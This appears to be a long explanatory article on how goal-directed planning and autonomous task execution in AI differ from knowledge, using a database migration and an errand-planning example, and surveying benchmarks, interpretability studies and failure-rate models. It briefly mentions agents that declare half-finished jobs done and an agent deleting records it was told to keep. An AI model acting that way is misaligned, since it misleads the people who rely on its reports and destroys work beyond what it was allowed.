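# Goal-directed planning and autonomous task execution in advanced AI, as distinct from knowledge

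## Answering a question and carrying out a task

An AI system needs goal-directed planning and autonomous task execution to bring about a result over many steps, rather than just describe how someone might do so. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, distinguish these abilities from knowledge, which is what a system can correctly state or predict when asked. They make this distinction because scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system nearly always involve a system that pursues some outcome, rather than one that only knows a great deal.

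Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. A manager asks an AI system how to do this, and the system writes a good answer: take a backup, match the old columns to the new ones, copy the data in batches, compare the record counts, switch the applications over, and keep the old database for a month in case it is needed. The next day, the manager tells the same system to do the move over the weekend.

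Everything in Thursday's answer is still useful on Friday. The weekend job also takes:

- Access to both databases, a machine to run commands on and somewhere to put the copy. The field's word for the actions open to a system is affordances.
- A plan that fits this company's database and not databases in general. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where each would lead, for instance that copying the invoices before the customers will fail, because every invoice refers to a customer.
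- Execution, which means carrying the plan out step by step, keeping track of progress and recovering from errors. At three on Saturday morning batch 41 of 60 fails because somebody in 2009 typed the dates as words. The system has to notice, repair the dates and resume at batch 41, not at batch 1.
- Some tendency to carry on until the records are in the new database, and not to stop at a status message that sounds finished. This is goal-directedness, the propensity to use whatever abilities one has to bring about a particular outcome. It comes in degrees.
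- Permission, since the manager has gone home. Autonomy here means how far people allow a system to act without human approval.

A mistake can also do more harm when the system is carrying out a task, because a wrong command on Saturday can destroy the records, while a wrong line in Thursday's answer wastes some of the manager's time.

### From predicting text to acting

The system in the example is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model predicts text from a large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use billions or trillions of examples. Plenty of the writing concerns databases, including forum posts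 from people whose migrations have gone wrong, so the model can continue "before you copy the tables, you should" with sound advice. But pretraining adjusts the weights according to how well the predictions match the text, not whether any record reaches a new database.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from people who rate answers or from an automatic check, such as running the model's code to see whether it works. A practice version of the database move might give a reward of 1 if every record arrives intact and 0 otherwise. Over several steps, the usual objective is to maximize the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards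 count for a little less. Taking a backup on Friday brings no reward that day, but this kind of training can still teach a model to do it because it improves the chance of the reward on Sunday, which is where all its value comes from.

Reinforcement learning shapes a policy, which is the rule, explicit or learned, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves, and a language model's policy maps the text so far to more text. More training doesn't change this, so a language model cannot run a command on its own.

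A scaffold is ordinary software that lets a language model carry out tasks. It sends the model a description of the job, a list of the tools it may use and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces a line of text, such as a database command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result or error message to the text, and calls the model again. This loop may repeat thousands of times in a weekend. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals, and people now use the word for a language model in a loop like this.

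Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a simple loop, often limits how long a task an agent can finish. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Whether a model can move a database therefore depends partly on software that somebody else wrote.

Answering a question and carrying out a task also require different tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Grading Thursday's answer requires a list of questions and an answer key, while grading the weekend's work requires a running database, a scaffold and a way to check the final state of the records.

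### What agency consists of

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Intelligence includes both knowledge and the reasoning that combines pieces of knowledge into predictions or actions.

On one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs does not if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. If that training counted every cat double, the program would have a preference. By the same standard, a language model has no goals straight after pretraining, and later training on human feedback typically gives it some. A scaffold can also produce goal-directed behaviour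 from the pretrained model by writing a goal into the text and having the model predict what a person with that goal would do next.

This standard is easy to meet. A tendency to favor cats involves much less than persisting with a migration when things go wrong on a Saturday night, and formal definitions of a goal differ considerably in how much more they require.

The breakdown is also coarse where it matters most for the database. Bengio and colleagues count planning as a special kind of reasoning, which puts it under intelligence, and they give execution no pillar of its own. Yet a system could have all the relevant knowledge, reason well about any single step and still lose its place at batch 41. Chen and colleagues describe this pattern in models that solve very hard problems in one go but, when the work takes hours, forget an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. Knowledge,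 planning and execution need separate names so that researchers can test whether systems that are good at one are also good at the others.

Autonomy is not one of the three pillars, and researchers use the term inconsistently. Many treat it as increasing with ability, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They define five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and apply them all to one imaginary agent without changing its model or tools. The database system could likewise wait for the manager to approve each command, or run all weekend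 and leave a report for Monday. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea in a governance scheme with two ratings, in which an agent's capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy it may have.

Treating autonomy as a permission is useful in practice because it helps separate the reasons a system might not have acted. If the old database is still there on Monday morning, the system may have lacked the ability to delete it. It may have lacked the affordance, because its account had no deletion rights, or the permission, because the manager had told it to leave the old copy alone. It may also have had all three but lacked the propensity, meaning that it does not tend to delete things.

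The four look identical from outside, but they give very different assurance. An account without deletion rights protects the records whatever the system tends to do, while an instruction protects them only as far as the system tends to follow instructions. Approval doesn't reduce the harm if the deletion was a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes who must approve an action, which depends on the design of the oversight, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself.

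### Cases where the properties come apart

| | Knowledge | Goal-directedness | Affordances | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | Very wide | None | None | Does not arise |
| Locked-in expert | Deep | Strong | None | Makes no difference |
| Thermostat | Almost none | One temperature | One switch | Full |
| Chess engine | One game | Winning | Legal moves | Full, within the game |
| Capable assistant who must ask before every step | Wide | Moderate | Many | Very low |

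An encyclopaedia can contain a complete account of how to move a database, but it could not move one even with access to the system, because it has no policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation.

The locked-in expert is an example from Bengio and colleagues. A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but paralysed, and on their account has no affordances, however intelligent. This is an idealisation, because many real patients can move their eyes, and an expert who can blink yes or no to a colleague at a keyboard could slowly get a database moved. Bengio and colleagues make the corresponding point that an AI system shut inside an isolated computer still has some affordances if human operators interact with it.

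A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees despite an open window or a crowd of guests, yet it can answer almost no questions about rooms. Whether it has a "goal" is disputed, but it reliably produces one result despite interference, which an encyclopaedia does not. A chess engine also plans, and does so better than any human, but its actions are limited to moves on the board.

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can do well on benchmarks and still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also give the reverse case, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which works through many sums all day unsupervised.

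These cases show that the properties are distinct, but not whether they vary separately in language models. Thermostats and encyclopaedias are made in different ways, whereas most language models are made in similar ways, and the same training might well raise all of the properties at once.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, put this at just over two hours for software work and noted that a pop-up advertisement could derail an entire task. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the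 abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

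Progress is uneven, however. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete without further help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them. They fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, but do far better at checking on training runs. Models' judgment is weaker still. When METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

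The test tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it designs them this way so that a new hire with little context could finish a two-hour task in two hours. A database move with full documentation would fit that description, but not one where the only person who understood the date column had left the company.

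If the ability to carry out tasks is separate from knowledge, a model's scores on questions are weak evidence of how well it would carry out a task, and a developer could in principle improve one without the other. If they aren't separate, every gain in knowledge also makes the model better at carrying out tasks, and a developer can't improve either one alone.

The answer matters for risk because Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. They therefore propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. But they concede that someone could build an agent around such a knowledgeable system, even though it has no goals of its own, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, using a scaffold to carry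 out each answer, and feeding back what happened.

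## Planning and execution as abilities separate from knowledge

### A small planning problem

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions, a model of what each action does to the state, and a test of whether a state meets the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that passes the test.

Suppose a woman leaves home at 16:00 with three errands. She wants to post a parcel at a post office that closes at 17:00, collect a watch from a repair shop that closes at 17:15, and buy food at a supermarket that closes at 21:00. Each stop takes ten minutes, and she has to finish by closing time. The travel times in minutes are:

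| | Supermarket | Repair shop | Post office |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| From the supermarket | – | 10 | 35 |
| From the repair shop | 10 | – | 25 |

A state here is where she is, what time it is and which errands she has done. Each action is to go to one of the three places and do the errand there. The model adds the travel time and ten minutes to the clock, and counts the errand as done if the place is still open at the end. The goal test is whether all three errands are done. With three errands there are only six orders to try:

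| Order | Would finish each stop at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket, repair shop, post office | 16:15, 16:35, 17:10 | Post office shut |
| Supermarket, post office, repair shop | 16:15, 17:00, 17:35 | Repair shop shut |
| Repair shop, supermarket, post office | 16:20, 16:40, 17:25 | Post office shut |
| **Repair shop, post office, supermarket** | 16:20, 16:55, 17:40 | All done |
| Post office, repair shop, supermarket | 16:45, 17:20, 17:40 | Repair shop shut |
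| Post office, supermarket, repair shop | 16:45, 17:30, 17:50 | Repair shop shut |

She has to look ahead because two sensible rules of thumb fail. Going to the nearest place first sends her to the supermarket, and going to the place that closes first sends her to the post office.

She can save work by dropping a branch as soon as it can't succeed. If she starts at the post office, she can't finish at the repair shop before 17:20, so neither of the last two rows needs completing. This matters more in larger problems, because ten errands have 3,628,800 possible orders. Planning programs therefore rely on quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested one such estimate, which is decades old and is calculated as if actions never undo anything. Its ranking of problems closely matched their ranking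 by shortest plan length, with an average correlation of 0.93.

A woman with errands at a repair shop, a post office and a supermarket could know the three closing times, the six travel times and the length of a stop, which is all the information she needs, and still make the mistake of going to the supermarket first. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and an agent, which selects actions. It also distinguishes predicting a single step from chaining predictions into a simulation of many steps. A system that can say when someone leaving the repair shop at 16:20 will reach the post office can predict a single step. Planning requires simulating many steps and then comparing the results.

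### Explicit search and plans inside a network

Going through the six orders one by one is explicit search, which some AI systems do with purpose-built code. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches over a model of its environment before it picks a move, and an engineer can look up which branches it considered.

A network may also learn to plan without being given a search procedure. This is harder to establish, because a network that plays well might instead have learned many rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

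They applied this test to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given an explicit model of the game.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans with linear probes, very simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted which way the player would next step onto it and which way the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed much of the answer. The predicted pushes also formed routes from boxes to targets.

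In some levels the network first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network's plans became more accurate, as one would expect if it used the time to search.

The strongest evidence comes from editing the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers changed the network's internal activity so that it represented "never step here" along the short route and a first step along the long one. At the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% for random changes of about the same size. Similar edits to box routes worked 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for random changes. These results are hard to explain if the routes are a by-product that the network doesn't use. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in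 one other game and one other kind of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to do this.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets, even though it produces text one piece at a time. In an example that TIME described in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended in "grab it". At the break between the two lines, the model was already representing the word "rabbit", and it then wrote a second line that led up to that word. When the researchers changed this representation at the line break, the second line ended differently, but the same change at other points had no effect.

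In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the model's internal activity doesn't show that the model planned it. They give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is easy to predict but needs no plan.

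Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". They tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Only the largest got "an" right reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features that stood for "accountant", the models that had succeeded did worse. When they made those features five times as strong, models that had failed did much better.

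The evidence on couplets is more mixed. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found that these models rarely worked backward from the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The results differ partly because that study looks for a family of rhymes at the end of the first line rather than one chosen word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the end of the first line and the line break, more so in larger models.

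There is also some evidence of planning outside poetry. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded multi-step plans from a language model moving around a small grid. All of these plans are short, however. For a longer task like the database move, today's models mostly write out their reasoning before they act, and the plan appears in that text.

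### Language models on planning benchmarks

Between 2022 and 2024, several studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. Some researchers concluded that these models cannot plan, arguing that they imitate patterns in text rather than search through possible actions. This was a fair reading of the results at the time.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with newer models) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. A separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best specialised planner.

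These problems are harder than those in an older benchmark for language models, where block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and shortest plans of up to 16 steps. The new set has up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. The specialised planners still have some advantages. They often need only seconds on a single processor, and they remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan. In one domain, the best of the three solved 34 of 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

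Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string. This leaves the planning problem exactly as it was, and makes no difference to a specialised planner, but it removes whatever help a model gets from knowing what a truck is. The results give a rough idea of how much each model's planning leans on knowledge:

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
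|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

A model may still recognise a familiar domain after its terms are renamed. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the four it never recognised, renaming reduced the total number of problems it solved by only seven. Debnath and colleagues renamed progressively more of the terms in block-stacking problems, and the tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every term renamed. The model never refused to try, but it proposed more malformed or impossible actions.

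Planning may itself be more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. The simplest statistical model that fitted the pattern of right answers had two abilities, and being good at one didn't make up for being bad at the other. The first is judging which actions are possible now and what they would lead to, such as working out that a woman would finish at a repair shop at 17:20. The second is judging what can be reached at all and what every successful plan must pass through, such as seeing that she has to start at the repair shop.

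Bigger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, though, so it is unclear whether frontier models have the same weakness. They must have at least partly overcome it to solve the competition problems.

Frontier models still plan worse than people in some settings. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning with puzzles about topology, which is roughly how things are connected or enclosed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages on the full core set, at 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. Every model scored lower on planning than on reasoning. On the easy planning puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 82%, while people solved almost all of them.

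So current language models can plan, sometimes better than programs built for it, but how well they do depends on the kind of problem.

### Carrying out a plan

Even with a perfect plan, the woman still has to carry it out. As in the database move, she has to keep track of the state, notice errors, recover from them and stay on the task. If she gets to the repair shop and realizes she left the parcel on the kitchen table, she needs a new plan, because the old one had only five minutes to spare.

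An AI agent's ability to track the state of a task is easy to confuse with its capacity for long text. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model may have the whole log of the database move in its input and still act as if batch 40 had failed.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true. Someone can recite every principle of chess strategy and still play badly. His main argument was that denying this difference leads to a regress. If acting intelligently always meant first consulting a rule, then picking the right rule at the right moment would also be an intelligent act, which would require another rule, and so on. At some point a person has to apply a rule well without consulting another one. Other philosophers,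 notably Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, have replied that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". But they don't deny that people can state a rule and fail to follow it, and that is what matters for testing.

In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage from head injuries. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning*, the patients did well on a wide range of standard tests but struggled with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and set priorities. One was the Multiple Errands Test, in which people go around real shops with a list of things to do and some rules to follow.

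Standard tests miss the problem because examiners rarely require anyone to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes or to handle competing tasks, as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains. An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* separates planning from execution more directly. It reports that patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on a related test because they broke the rules while following their plan, not because the plan was poor.

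These patients show that a person can lose much of the ability to get errands done while keeping the abilities that ordinary tests measure. Short, well-structured tests can miss this loss entirely, which is a good reason to be suspicious of such tests for AI. The cases don't show that a language model has separate parts for knowledge and execution. The patients lost an ability through injury, but a model that loses its place in a task may never have had that ability, because its training didn't require it.

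### How errors compound

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reports that AI agents often seemed to have more trouble with putting many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. This can happen even if the individual steps get no harder.

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. Then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The system succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives a task length of n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

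| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. All 60 batches of the database move would succeed about 55% of the time at 99% per batch, and about 94% of the time at 99.9%.

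Catching and repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a system fails at 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its failures, 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected failure. It has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. A system could therefore become much better at long tasks without getting any better at the individual steps.

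This assumes that the system can repair the damage, which it can't do if it has deleted the only copy of the records. It also assumes that the system can tell that something went wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed attempts by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. But agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

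The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation, and it can fail in either direction:

- Tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a system never fails on half its tasks and fails at 2% of steps on the other half. It succeeds at 99% of steps overall, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, not 37%.
- One error can cause others. If batch 12 goes into the wrong table, every later batch that refers to it fails as well.
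- Checks can share the blind spot of the work they check. A model that misread the format of the dates will probably misread it again when it looks over the result, so it won't catch 90% of those errors.

METR's data show this kind of dependence. When an agent attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count in which all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

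### Testing execution with the plan supplied

An agent may fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan or makes a mistake in carrying out the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to test only execution by giving each model both the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was given as one or more words on each turn, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

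Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But with one word per turn and no written reasoning, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge, which people usually credit for a larger model's advantage.

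The errors were also not independent. Models became less accurate as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues considered whether the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes caused the decline. To find out, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, although the largest models hardly had this problem. When the history contained more errors, accuracy fell further, and a larger model didn't help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

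Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. This is consistent with Ryle's argument, since "check your answer" is one more rule that the model has to apply well.

Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model favor the right answer over the likely continuation, or the models may benefit from no longer seeing their earlier thinking, which lets them approach each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't think first, which supports the second explanation.

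Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that used thinking, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120.

These results support treating execution as a separate ability, because models with the same plan and the same knowledge differed enormously in how long they could keep going. But adding numbers is very different from moving a database, because each step has only one correct answer, nothing unexpected happens, and a model gets no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The models are also from 2025, and those that did worst answered without thinking first.

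### Failure per minute of work

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so it is hard to count the steps an agent has completed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's half-life is then the task length that it completes half the time.

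Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the task length an agent can complete with 80% reliability is about a third of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 90% reliability the fraction is a seventh, and for 99% it is a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close to the predicted third.

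Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People fit the pattern less well. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so the model predicts a success rate of roughly 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the figures may mix people of different ability, with the stronger ones making up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

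In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve. In this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

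The value of k matters most where people need high reliability. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate (k = 1) implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to about half a minute. Ord notes that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives much longer times at 99%, and concludes that nobody really knows the true figure.

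Zhao shows that a falling failure rate in the data isn't enough to conclude that agents settle into a task once they get past the beginning. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and the tasks still running are mostly easy. The overall failure rate then falls even if it stays constant within every task. When Zhao simulated such a case, the fitted k was 0.53, which would look like strong evidence of a falling rate within tasks.

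Running the same task several times helps distinguish the two explanations, because differences in difficulty between tasks make repeated attempts at the same task more likely to have the same outcome. Zhao mentions a separate analysis of METR's data that used repeated attempts and found values of k above 1, which would mean the risk of failure rises during a task. But that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

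Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task where a program could check every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists that the models had to refer to. An agent may therefore do worse, even at the start of a long task, than its accuracy on short tasks suggests.

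### Short tests of persistence and adaptability

Long tests are expensive to build and run, and they mix many abilities together. In a 2025 conference paper, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to measure some of the underlying abilities with small, automatically generated tests. They chose persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which they expected agents to need before working reliably on long tasks.

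SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) with scores on a simple adaptability test based on an idea from developmental psychology. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8 with SWE-bench. One test that takes only about ten steps also correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds of steps.

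If this holds up, researchers could cheaply get an early indication of how a new model will do on long tasks. It is weaker evidence that adaptability makes an agent good at fixing software. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly across models even if they measure quite different abilities. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their method correctly predicted agents' scores on SWE-bench, but with large error bars.

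## What it means for a system to have a goal

In the planning and execution tests, researchers supplied a goal and measured how well a system reached it. That leaves open what it takes for a system to have a goal at all. Definitions disagree about this so widely that on one of them a falling stone has a goal. Five cases bring out the differences:

- A stone falls off a cliff.
- A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees.
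- A chess engine beats everyone who plays against it.
- A rat has pressed a lever for sugar pellets so many times that it now presses out of habit.
- A language model with a browser and a payment card has instructions to book its user three days at a conference in Lisbon for under €900.

| | Stone | Thermostat | Chess engine | Rat | Booking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour maximises some utility function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
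| Treating it as rational helps to predict it | No | Slightly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| It reaches one outcome despite obstacles | No | A few obstacles | On the board | A few obstacles | Varies |
| It changes course when the outcome loses its value | No | No | If it searches | No | Probably, mostly |

### Maximising a utility function

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results to get the action's expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility.

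An agent that breaks those conditions can lose money. Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. He ends up with a banana again, three pence poorer. Some researchers took such arguments, called coherence arguments, to show that a very capable AI would have to pursue goals, because it would not waste resources like this.

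Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, denied that this follows. He relied on an older observation, that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. The proof is short. Take any system and call its policy π. Over its lifetime it observes o₁, does a₁, observes o₂, does a₂, and so on up to aₙ. Now define a utility function over whole histories:

U(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = 1 if every action in the history is the one π would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise.

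A system that follows π always gets a utility of 1, and no other behaviour could get more, so the system maximises U whatever it does. (If π picks some actions at random, U can give a 1 to every history that π might produce.) The stone maximises a function that gives 1 to falling exactly as it falls. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that just twitches. Even the man with the banana maximises U if U gives 1 to the history in which he goes round the circle.

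The bare definition therefore excludes nothing. It also predicts nothing, because nobody can write U down without already knowing what the system will do.

One repair is to make U depend only on how things end up, not on the actions along the way. The man then fails the test, because he has the same fruit and less money. The stone still passes, because a function that prefers lower positions depends only on outcomes. The assumption that only outcomes matter may well be reasonable for an AI whose developers reward it for results, but it is an assumption about training and doesn't follow from the theorem. AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

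*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's logic, but suggests a better test, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest way to predict it is to work out the consequences of its actions. A stone is not goal-directed by this test, because the law of gravity is shorter than any account of what the stone prefers.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its maker intended, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without examining its insides. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts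 that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

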